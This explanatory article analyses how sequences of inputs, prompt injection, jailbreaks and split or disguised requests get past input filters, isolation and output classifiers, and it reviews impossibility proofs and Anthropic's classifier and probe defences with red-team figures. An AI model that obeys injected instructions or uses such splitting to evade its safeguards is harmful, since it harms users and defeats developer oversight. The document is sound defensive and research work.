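# Input chains that get past validation and isolation in safety-aligned language models

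## Input checks, isolation and safety training in a language model

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly computing which piece is likely to come next and adding it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these programs into assistants by training them further on conversations. Part of that training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules, and a model trained this way is called safety-aligned. Because the training is imperfect, developers add other protections. Input validation is any check that determines whether an input may reach the model or one of its tools, such as a filter that blocks requests for weapon designs. Isolation is any measure that prevents untrusted text, such as a stranger's email, from having the same authority as trusted instructions.

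An input chain is a sequence of inputs that each pass these checks but together break the rule the checks enforce. Why this can happen depends on what each check inspects and when it runs. This section describes attack methods only in general terms, by which check failed and why.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a woman asks the assistant in her mail program to check whether the plumber has confirmed for Thursday and, if so, to reply that nine o'clock suits her. This assistant is an agent, meaning that it acts through tools.

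The company behind the mail program has written standing instructions covering what the assistant is for, which tools it has and what it must not do. The application puts these at the start of the conversation, followed by the user's message. An input filter reads her message first. This filter is usually a classifier that labels text as allowed or blocked, and it can be a separate model or a probe on the main model's internal activity. Her message about plumbers contains nothing forbidden, so the filter lets it through.

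OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that records its source: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The application, not the model, sets the role. In this case, the model first outputs a tool call, a message whose recipient field names the mail-search tool. The application runs the search, adds the plumber's email to the conversation as a new message with the role "tool", and runs the model again. The model then makes another tool call, which sends the reply. Finally, it writes a sentence to the user and marks its turn as finished, and an output filter checks that sentence before she sees it.

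A filter that reads only the closing sentence runs too late to stop the emailed reply to the plumber. OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse.

Several parties have now written into the same conversation, and they don't have equal standing. In OpenAI's scheme the ranking runs roughly as follows.

| Text | Who wrote it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for the model | The AI company | Highest; no message can override them |
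| Standing instructions | The developer of the mail program | Binding within the AI company's rules |
| The request about the plumber | The user | Binding within both sets of rules above |
| The plumber's email | An outsider | No authority; information only |
| Earlier replies and tool calls | The model | No authority |

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, sets a similar order of trust, with Anthropic first, then "operators" (its word for developers), then users. The order is not strict, since users have some protections that an operator cannot remove. Documents, search results and tool results count as "conversational inputs". If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but should not simply follow them.

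The "no authority" row has exceptions, because users can give a text authority. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the conventions in the project's README file, even though the model receives that file as tool output. A random web page doesn't deserve the same trust, so the model has to judge whether a given text does. The user gave even the plumber's email a little influence by making her reply depend on what it says.

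### What safety training does and why it has gaps

After its first training, a language model will continue almost any text. Developers then train it on example conversations and, commonly, on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes the answers that raters prefer more probable, and it can make refusals of harmful requests very probable. The training shifts probabilities rather than adding a rule that the program checks before each answer, and it does so most dependably on inputs that resemble the training examples.

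The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes two sources of gaps in safety training. First, a model acquires its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training includes, so it can understand inputs that it never learned to refuse. Second, developers train the same model to do what users ask and to decline some requests, and an input can bring these aims into conflict.

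OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect its specification. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith concede that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect" the ideals they set out. Training therefore makes refusal likely but not certain, and the filters and barriers around the model exist for the cases where it fails to refuse.

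### Is this allowed, and who is asking?

Validation and isolation deal with different questions, and two simple cases show how far apart the questions are.

In one case, a user asks for something that the AI company forbids. The user is entitled to give instructions, and the request arrives in the right place with the right label, so isolation does not stop it. The problem is the content, which only a filter or the model's own refusal can stop. In the other case, an incoming email contains a line telling the assistant to forward some invoices. Forwarding invoices is ordinary office work, so there is no reason for a filter for harmful content to block it. The instruction is illegitimate only because of who wrote it, and the assistant should have obeyed if the user had typed the same words.

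Validation can be as crude as a list of banned phrases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against relying on such lists because an attacker can reword a blocked phrase in endless ways. Classifiers can do better because they learn from examples instead of matching exact words, and developers run them on inputs, outputs or both. NIST still treats them as supplementary assurance, one layer among several.

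Isolation also comes in weaker and stronger forms. A developer can label untrusted text, which OpenAI advises doing with a dedicated "untrusted text" block or a structured data format. The AI company can train the model to give such text less weight. The developer can also place a barrier outside the model, such as a reference monitor, a small fixed program that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect.

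Some products use validation in place of isolation, with a classifier that scans incoming documents for anything that looks like an instruction to the assistant. This helps, but the classifier has to infer from the wording alone whether a sentence is an attack. If the classifier is a language model, it is also vulnerable to injected instructions, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

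### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

The two cases above correspond to the two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. The attacker is what NIST calls the system's "primary user". The harm falls on people affected by the use of the output and on the developer whose restrictions failed. Refusal training and content filters are meant to prevent jailbreaks.

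In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads for its user. The attacker needs only some control over a document, web page or message that the assistant will read, and never interacts with the assistant directly. The user is typically the victim, and isolation is the defense that should stop the attack.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that people had previously assumed that a model's attacker was also the person prompting it. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4, and on test applications of their own. Email was a natural case because anyone can send text to a mailbox, and an assistant that reads mail, has access to personal data and can send messages gives an outsider a way to plant instructions and extract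 that data. They also noticed that some systems of the time filtered what the user typed but not what the model retrieved. Those systems are now old, but the attacker is still an outsider who targets the user through text the model retrieves.

Writers use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" differently. The programmer Willison (2024) argued that they are not the same thing, and he faulted an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for classifying jailbreaks as prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks under the broader heading of "direct prompting attacks", along with direct prompt injection, in which a user adds instructions to the developer's more trusted ones. For example, a customer might try to persuade a shop's AI sales assistant to ignore its pricing rules, which would lose the shop money if it worked.

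In mixed cases, a user copies a passage from a web page and pastes it into a request without reading it closely. Any instructions hidden in the passage then arrive as part of the user's message, with the user's authority. OpenAI asks its models to infer where such pasted text begins and ends, and to check with the user before doing anything consequential. Narisetty and colleagues see this case as evidence of a general weakness in isolation, because every scheme that sorts text by source depends on correct source labels.

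### One stream of tokens

Nothing forces the model to follow the labels, because it receives them in the same sequence as the text they label. The application converts the whole conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sequence includes the developer's rules, the user's request, the plumber's email and the role labels, and the model computes the next token from all of them together. David C writes that there is no "data" and there are no "instructions" inside the model, only ever the next token.

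Security engineers have seen this kind of confusion before, in SQL injection. SQL is a formal language for giving commands to databases. A website that looks up customers by surname might build its command by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a line of SQL. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database reads the combined line as one command and carries out the visitor's part along with the developer's. The attack is nearly thirty years old and, according to David C, peaked around 2010.

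Parameterised queries solved this problem. The website first sends the command with a gap where the surname belongs, and the database parses it and fixes its structure. The website then supplies the surname, which the database treats as a value whatever characters it contains. No surname can become a command, so no one has to recognise malicious ones. Narisetty and colleagues find the same pattern in other old vulnerabilities, such as web pages that ran code from visitors' comments, and summarise it as "detection lost and structure won". They work for a company that builds structural defences, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the history of SQL injection supports it.

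Natural language has no equivalent of the SQL grammar that lets a parser distinguish commands from values. An English sentence such as "send the report to the accountant" has the same form whether it is the user's order, a line in a story or a stranger's attempt to give orders. Role labels are a weaker substitute for grammar, because a model's tendency to follow them is learned, whereas a database always treats a surname entered as a value as a value. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that when a passage's writing style conflicts with its label, style has more influence on which role the model internally assigns to it, which fits this account.

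Databases and assistants also differ in purpose. A surname never needs to be a command, so a database loses nothing by separating data from commands. People use assistants so that incoming text will affect what happens next. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, create a calendar entry. The outsider's text has to influence an action, so complete separation would prevent the assistant from doing the task.

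David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C thinks it quite possible that language models will never be fixed completely, and advises designers to limit what a confused model could do. The argument is based on how current models work and does not prove that every possible design has this flaw, but it does explain why better labels alone have not solved the problem.

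### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack or defence is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attack achieves its stated goal. Whether attempts or scenarios are counted greatly affects the rate. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, under indirect prompt injection in coding tasks. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

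If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 4.7%, that gives about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The reported rates are lower, so the attempts did not all have the same independent chance of success. Attacks probably succeeded early in some scenarios and failed throughout in others. A defence that looks strong against a single attempt may still be weak against an attacker who can try many times.

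Averages can also mislead. In their own tests on a small open model without added defences, Narisetty and colleagues measured a mean success rate of 25.8%, but the rate was 58.3% in a workplace-chat setting, 19.0% in banking and zero in a set of office tasks. In the office task whose record they examined, the model read the planted instruction and kept answering the user's question.

It also matters whether the attacker knew about the defence. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted with that knowledge. A fixed list of test attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, and NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could achieve. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who controls at least one source of untrusted text, knows the system's design, including its defences, and can keep trying. The attacker cannot alter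 the model's weights or the program that enforces the policy.

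## Why checks on separate inputs can miss what they add up to

No single input in an input chain does the damage, so there may not be one that a check should have stopped, and a more accurate check may not help. This differs from an attack in which someone sends a hundred versions of one forbidden request, hoping that one gets through.

### A definition

A check *v* takes one input and returns "pass" or "block". In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe such checks in terms of a set of permitted strings, chosen by the company that runs the model. The check lets through any string in the set and replaces any other with a permitted one, such as a polite refusal. The same description fits checks on a model's outputs, and both kinds of check judge one string at a time.

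Now take a sequence of inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and write *E*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) for their combined effect. This includes what the system does and also what a person can work out from its answers. The sequence is a chain if

1. *v*(*x*ᵢ) = pass for every *i*;
2. the rule forbids *E*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ);
3. the rule does not forbid *E*(*x*ᵢ) for any single *i*.

The last condition excludes repeated independent tries. If the 63rd of a hundred attempts succeeds, the other 99 contributed nothing to it, and it would have been just as likely to succeed if it had come first. The success rates Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, which rise with the number of attempts, measure this kind of persistence. In each success the defence failed on a single input, so a better defence against single inputs would lower the rates. An attacker who learns from each failure and rewords the next attempt is still not building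 a chain, as long as every attempt starts a new conversation. Within one conversation the distinction is less clear, because the failed attempts are part of the model's input each time it answers.

### Four things that people call chains

When a conversation escalates gradually, each turn goes slightly further than the one before, and the model combines them because it reads all the earlier turns before it answers. The conversation ends with the model writing something forbidden. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that a filter on outputs still has a chance to catch that single forbidden text.

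A user may be able to split a harmful request into parts so that each question and answer is acceptable on its own. The user asks for each part in a separate conversation, then combines the answers without the model. Glukhov and colleagues call such a user an "inferential adversary", whose success depends on what they can infer from the answers. They contrast this with a "security adversary", who needs the model to produce a particular forbidden output. Ordinary jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks by security adversaries.

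Rewriting one input several times does not make it a chain under the definition above. If someone translates a request and then encodes the translation, the model still receives a single input, and the check fails because it does not detect what that input means. The same is true of attacks that split a suspicious word within one message, even though researchers call this "payload splitting". The distinction matters later in this section because the best-known impossibility proofs are mostly about disguised inputs rather than chains.

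The remaining case is a path through several components. An agent reads a document and writes a note, another program picks up the note, and a tool acts on it. Each component may have its own check, so the definition needs a separate *v*ᵢ for each step. Every check can work correctly on its own input while the path as a whole lets a stranger's text trigger an action that the stranger had no right to order. In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues note that a tool such as an email interface might itself combine permitted outputs into forbidden behaviour, without a person having to assemble them.

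### A hotel with sixteen rooms

Suppose a hotel has sixteen rooms with one guest in each. The assistant at the front desk must not reveal which guest is in which room, and a filter blocks any answer that contains both a guest's name and a room number. At check-in, the desk gives out sixteen numbered luggage tags in random order.

Someone asks which tag is on Ms Larsen's suitcase so they can carry it to her taxi. The assistant answers that it is tag 7. Later the same person asks for the porters' delivery list, which gives a room for every tag and contains no names. The list shows tag 7 going to room 12, so the two pieces of information together reveal Ms Larsen's room.

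| What the asker has | Rooms Ms Larsen could be in | Information leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answer | 16, all equally likely | 0 bits |
| The tag number only | 16, all equally likely | 0 bits |
| The porters' list only | 16, all equally likely | 0 bits |
| Both answers | 1 | 4 bits |

Identifying one room out of sixteen equally likely ones takes four bits of information, because each bit halves the number of possibilities. Neither answer alone gives any information about which room it is. No filter that checks the answers separately can detect the leak, because the secret is revealed only by comparing them.

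### The inference problem

Database administrators faced this problem long before anyone needed to protect a language model. Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983) gives the example of an engineering department with one female professor. The department's database withholds individual salaries but releases the total for all professors and the total for the men. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the woman's salary. Database researchers call the task of preventing such indirect disclosures the inference problem.

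Denning and Schlorer explain why refusing statistics about very small groups fails when it is the only check. In one of their tables, the database should refuse to give a count of 1, but a user can work it out by subtracting a count of 7 from a count of 8, both of which look harmless.

Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *NCSC Technical Report* 005, written for the US National Computer Security Center, describe a case close to the hotel's. An employee's name and a salary figure may each be harmless to release, while the fact that this employee earns this salary is sensitive. They stress that such leaks do not come from anyone penetrating a security mechanism; every mechanism can work as designed. They distinguish pairings like this one, which good database design and labelling can control, from collections that become sensitive because of their size. Effective enforcement for such collections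 was still a research question when they wrote.

### The argument, one premise at a time

The general argument that chains get through is short.

1. The rule is about the combined effect of the inputs.
2. The check reads one input at a time.
3. Some inputs are harmless enough separately that the check has to pass each of them, yet have a forbidden effect together.
4. Therefore some chain passes.

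If a filter must judge each input independently of the others, it will treat the porters' list the same way whether or not anyone has asked about a suitcase. This logic is sound and nearly trivial, so any real disagreement is about whether the premises hold for a given system.

Some rules can be enforced by checking each action separately. For example, if an assistant may not send mail outside the company, no series of messages that each obey the rule can break it together. A developer who can restate a rule as a condition on single actions therefore removes the problem for that rule. Many rules are hard to restate this way, because dangerous help or a secret can be given out in parts that each pass a check.

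The claim that the check *has* to pass the parts deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The hotel could refuse to give the porters' list to anyone who isn't a porter, with very little inconvenience. The argument shows that either some chain passes or the check blocks something harmless, and how much blocking it matters varies greatly from case to case.

In the 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues consider the extreme case of splitting a forbidden text into letters. A model that refused to print letters would be useless, so any forbidden text has permissible parts if split far enough. They also see that this case poses no threat, because a person who requests the right letters in the right order must already know the text. A split request is dangerous only when the asker knows how the parts fit together but lacks the parts themselves, or when something else puts them together. This condition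 is much narrower than the claim that any text can be split, and they recommend judging the risk case by case.

### Would a check with memory see the whole?

Developers can give a check memory of earlier inputs so that it doesn't assess each one in isolation, and some classifiers for language models now read a whole exchange instead of one message.

A check that remembers earlier inputs can stop some chains. In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) studied programs that monitor a sequence of actions and decide whether to allow the next one. He ranked the rules these programs can enforce by how much the program has to remember. One example is the "Chinese Wall" policy, under which a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's. Either file is fine alone, so a check can enforce the policy only if it records which files each consultant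 has opened.

Whether a program can enforce a rule also depends on what it records. Fong constructs a rule that allows four actions in only two complete orders, *abcd* and *badc*. A program that records which actions have occurred, but not their order, is in the same state after *ab* as after *ba*. It must allow *c* next to permit *abcd* and *d* next to permit *badc*, so it also permits *abdc*, which the rule forbids.

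Even a monitor with a full record cannot enforce every rule. Basin et al. (2012) summarise Schneider's earlier result that a monitor watching a program run can enforce a rule only if the sequence of actions is enough to show whether the program complies, and if a sequence that ends up compliant never breaks the rule along the way. Memory therefore helps when the monitor sees all the parts and they reveal the breach.

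In the hotel example, the desk can refuse someone the list if it has a record of giving that person Ms Larsen's tag number, but this doesn't work if a friend asks for the list instead. Database research usually assumes that people don't share answers. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022) makes this assumption because, if users did share answers, there would be no point in giving them different permissions. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026), which is about systems that look up documents for a language model, does allow for accounts working together, but its guarantee holds only while the number of colluding accounts stays below a limit set in advance. The hotel could instead treat all askers as one person, but then, once it had told anyone about a suitcase, it could never again give a porter the list.

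The check must also account for how the parts combine, which for salary totals is a matter of algebra. Denning and Schlorer describe an "audit expert", a program that stores past queries about sums as rows of a matrix with one column per person. When a new query would expose one person's exact value, a row appears with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For *N* people, each update takes on the order of *N*² steps, which may be practical for a small database. However, the program misses approximate disclosures, and no efficient way is known to choose the largest set of statistics that is safe to release. A stricter method refuses queries whose groups overlap too much, but it blocks so many ordinary queries that Denning and Schlorer dismiss it as of no practical interest.

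*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) describes a more ambitious design. The system keeps a probabilistic estimate of what each user believes about the data, and runs a query only if the user's beliefs would still be within the permitted bounds afterwards. This is about as close as a check comes to judging all of a user's queries together. It relies on a good model of what users know and on each user having a single account. Ashby and colleagues list specialised knowledge, common knowledge and common sense among the things people draw inferences from, and none of these is in the database. A language model's users have all of them, and can ask about nearly anything.

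Refusals can also reveal information. Suppose the asker knows that Ms Larsen has tag 7 and asks for each room's tag in turn. The desk answers truthfully except when the answer would complete the match. It names the tags for rooms 1 to 11 and refuses at room 12, which reveals that room 12 is hers. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, describes the remedy, "simulatable" auditing, in which refusals provably reveal nothing about the actual values because the decision to refuse is made without looking at the true answer. Here the desk would have to stop answering all questions about tags and rooms as soon as it had given out the tag number, which is safer but less convenient for everyone else.

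A check with memory catches more chains, but not all of them. A chain can still get through if its inputs combine outside what the check has stored or in ways it cannot determine.

### How much can *k* answers leak?

In their 2024 paper Glukhov and colleagues try to put a ceiling on the damage. Let *p*₀ be the asker's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question before the exchange, and *p* the belief afterwards. They define the leakage as

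*p* · log(*p* / *p*₀),

which comes out in bits if the logarithm has base 2. At the hotel the belief goes from 1/16 to 1, so the leakage is 4 bits. Multiplying by *p* looks odd, but there is a reason for it. A belief that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and one that rises from 0.001 to 0.009 have both grown ninefold, although the second asker still knows almost nothing. With the extra factor the leakages are about 2.85 bits and 0.03 bits.

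Now suppose that a provider can guarantee an expected leakage of at most ε bits from any single answer. One would like to conclude that *k* answers leak at most *k*ε bits. Twenty answers at half a bit each would then leak at most 10 bits, enough to pick out one possibility from 1,024. The theorem that Glukhov and colleagues prove, for a safeguard that treats each question without knowledge of the others, has an additional term:

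total leakage ≤ *k*ε + *D*.

Here *D* measures how much the answers depend on one another once the secret is given. If the secret fixes every answer, or if the answers are independent given the secret, *D* is zero and the simple bound holds. The hotel example meets neither condition. Even a person who already knows that Ms Larsen is in room 12 can learn her tag number from the porters' list, so the two answers depend on each other through something besides the secret. With two answers and ε = 0, the simple bound would give zero leakage, but the true figure is 4 bits, all of which comes from *D*.

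The paper also describes a defence that keeps leakage within a chosen limit, ε. The system returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns an empty one. The value of *t* is ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak, capped at 1. If the worst answer leaks 4 bits and the provider will tolerate half a bit, one answer in eight gets through. To keep the total for twenty answers to half a bit, the provider can let each leak only 0.025 bits, so one answer in 160 gets through, even if *D* is zero. The system's usefulness to honest users falls in the same proportion for the questions the defence covers. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general trade-off. An honest user can learn much from a system protected in this way only if what they want to know is sufficiently separate from the forbidden knowledge, or if the answers push a would-be attacker towards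 permitted conclusions.

The bound gives the most that a set of answers could leak, so it does not predict how often people succeed in misusing a model. Twenty answers that repeat one fact may leak no more than one answer does. To use the bound, a provider would have to find the worst case over every question and every state of prior knowledge, which would be very hard for a general-purpose model. In the paper's experiments with 2024 models, split questions conveyed more hazardous knowledge on average than a standard jailbreak did, and the difference was significant in three of four comparisons. The experiments measured particular models and filters, and the theorem did not predict the size of the effect.

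### Proofs that a perfect filter cannot exist

The remaining results are mostly about single inputs or outputs. They apply to chains indirectly, because they limit how well each link can be checked.

Glukhov and colleagues begin the 2023 paper with Rice's theorem. It states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. A filter therefore cannot judge every piece of code by its behaviour without error. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, whose inputs and memory are finite, but argue that the difficulty of detecting malicious software shows the same problem in practice. More importantly for safety, the theorem does not rule out a filter that refuses whenever it is unsure, because such a filter does not need a perfect verdict on every program.

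Their other proof is about disguised outputs. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer on request, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that the filter has no information about which transformation the user chose. It also assumes that a forbidden text stays forbidden when disguised. For any permitted text and any forbidden text, some reversible transformation turns the forbidden one into the permitted one. The permitted text might therefore be the forbidden one in disguise, so the filter has to block it. As a result, the filter must permit either everything or nothing.

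That proof depends on what a text might encode. A weather forecast could encode anything, but no sensible filter would block it for that reason. Real filters rely on what is likely, and they can often use the user's request as well as the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result does not cover checks that consider inputs and outputs together, although they expect split requests to remain a problem for those checks. They recommend treating filtering as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, rather than expecting a better classifier to solve it.

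In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) replace the all-knowing user with a difference in computing power. A filter normally has to use much less computation than the model it protects. They ask why an equally powerful filter wouldn't be used in place of the model, and who would guarantee that the filter was safe. They then use a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device for sealing a message quickly so that opening it takes a long, fixed amount of computation. One version requires squaring a number *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else must do the squarings one after another, and extra computers do not help.

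Ball and colleagues' main theorem states that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The attacker puts the harmful instruction inside a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the random choices of wording that any innocent text involves. Only the model has enough time to solve it. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model has a public key, the proof also covers slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on outputs, even filters that run longer than the model. In that proof, however, they construct the standard of harm along with the model, and no filter can consult that standard directly.

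The theorem shows that a model with this weakness exists, not that every model has it. The model in the proof contains machinery for finding and opening hidden puzzles, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They respond that contrived weaknesses tend to become real, and cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity cost more than 60 million dollars. That is a fair reason not to promise customers a perfect filter, but we can't use it to estimate how often an ordinary filter around an ordinary model will fail. The result on prompt filters also doesn't cover filters that can use the model's internals, such as probes, and Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to draw on what happens inside the model.

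In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (July 2026), Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay consider ordinary models. They assume that safety training lowers the probability of harmful outputs without bringing any of them to zero, and that a filter may query the model at most *q* times for each prompt. From these assumptions they infer that for each *q* there is a "harm floor", a positive rate of harmful output that no such filter can get below.

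The starting point is correct but weak. If training multiplies a positive probability by a positive number, the result is positive, but it could be so small that nobody would see the output in the lifetime of the universe. The floor has a more serious problem. The definition of a filter allows one that answers every prompt with the same refusal. That filter makes no queries and produces no harm, so the claim cannot hold for all filters as stated. It needs a requirement that the filter remain useful, which Ball and colleagues include for theirs. Dutt and colleagues give only sketches of their proofs, and in one case the sketch does not match the theorem. The theorem's floor is proportional to *d*/*m*, where *m* is the number of queries and *d* measures the complexity of the harmful set, so it shrinks as the number of queries increases. The sketch uses *m*/*d*, which grows.

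Dutt and colleagues' experiments are more informative than their proofs. They put filters around several models and varied the number of queries. With the best filter, the share of outputs labelled harmful fell from 42% at one query to 28% at sixteen and 26% at sixty-four for a small Llama model, and from 24% to 12% to 9% for a much larger Nemotron model. Dutt and colleagues read these curves as levelling off at floors above zero, which is plausible for the small model. For the large one, the rate still fell by a quarter between sixteen and sixty-four queries, so the data do not show where it would stop. Keywords were used both to select this filter's answer and to judge which answers were harmful, and the prompts were selected to cause trouble. Dutt and colleagues accept that their floors are evidence of remaining risk in the settings they tested, not lower bounds for every possible safeguard.

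## Filters that judge the whole exchange

A filter that misses a combination because it reads the parts separately should do better if it reads them together. Since 2025, developers have widened what their filters read from single messages to a question with its answer, then to conversations, accounts and groups of accounts. Wider filters catch things that narrower ones can't, but they also require developers to store more of what people write, and they can misjudge innocent users in new ways.

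### Separate filters for questions and answers

Anthropic described its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. Their "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with, and is separate from *Claude's Constitution*. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic generated artificial training examples from the rules and trained two classifiers on them, one to read the user's input and one to read the model's output.

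According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the pair cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that the model's own training would have let through. Anthropic also paid outsiders to try to break the system, and they found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many forbidden questions. The pair increased computation by 23.7% and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

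Later testing found that filters judging inputs and outputs separately missed some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a harmful request could escape the input filter if its pieces were scattered among harmless material, and that an answer could escape the output filter if it made sense only to someone who had also read the question. Disguises like these often make the model worse at its task, but the effect varies too much for a developer to rely on it.

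### Reading the answer with its question

The first remedy Cunningham and colleagues tried was an exchange classifier. It classifies the user's prompt on its own, as an input filter would. Then, as the model writes its answer, it evaluates each small batch of tokens together with the preceding conversation. If it flags the answer partway through, the system can stop there.

Judging the whole exchange should help for two reasons. Scattered pieces of a request often become recognisable once the model starts putting them together in its answer, and coded language is much easier to understand when read alongside the question. Anthropic's existing input classifier, made by further training its small model Claude Haiku 3.5, could do the new job without additional training. It cost about 50% more to run than the old pair of filters because the old output filter was a smaller model.

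To compare the systems, Anthropic asked red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, to find strategies that worked on eight forbidden questions about weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The red-teamers found 13 vulnerabilities of this kind in 695,000 attempts against the separate filters, and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt, although the rates they print give a ratio nearer 2.1.

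The ratio rests on a count of only two. If the systems had been equally good, and every attempt equally likely to succeed, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference. The time attackers needed also favours the exchange classifier. Red-teamers found four strategies that got the model to answer all eight questions against the old pair, after a self-reported average of 27 hours of work. They found one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The case for reading question and answer together rests at least as much on the reasoning behind it as on these counts.

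### A cheap probe, then a stronger classifier

Most exchanges are harmless, so running a compute-heavy classifier on all of them is wasteful. Anthropic's next version used a cascade of two classifiers. The first, about a third the size of the second, screened every exchange and passed on those that looked suspicious, roughly 10% of traffic. Because the first classifier only escalates and never refuses, its threshold for flagging an exchange can be low.

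If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange it checks, the small one uses about 0.33 on every exchange and the large one adds 0.1 on average. The small classifier, which runs first, therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, and the obvious next step was to replace it with something that needs almost no compute.

The replacement is a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra work is this weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues work out an example for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter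 classifier would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

The probe has to score unfinished exchanges, but its training labels apply to whole ones. If two exchanges opened with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turned harmful, ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful half the time, and the probe would learn to give it a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues changed the weighting so that passages the probe scores as harmless hardly count, while a confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd word would not trigger an alarm.

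In the final system the steps are as follows.

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the total is too high.

The formula for the combined score is

*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier).

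These scores are log-odds, a scale on which 0 means even odds. If the probe gives a score of 2 (an 88% chance of harm) and the classifier gives −2 (12%), the combined score is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, or about 55%. Whether the system refuses depends on the threshold Anthropic has set, and neither component can determine the outcome alone unless its score is very high or very low.

Combining a probe with an external classifier only helps if they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the verdicts of the probe and the external classifier differed more than those of two external classifiers, and the combination let through fewer attacks than either component. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for that comparison using the same exchanges they measured it on, which makes the result look slightly better than it should.

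### 1,700 hours of attacks

| System | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

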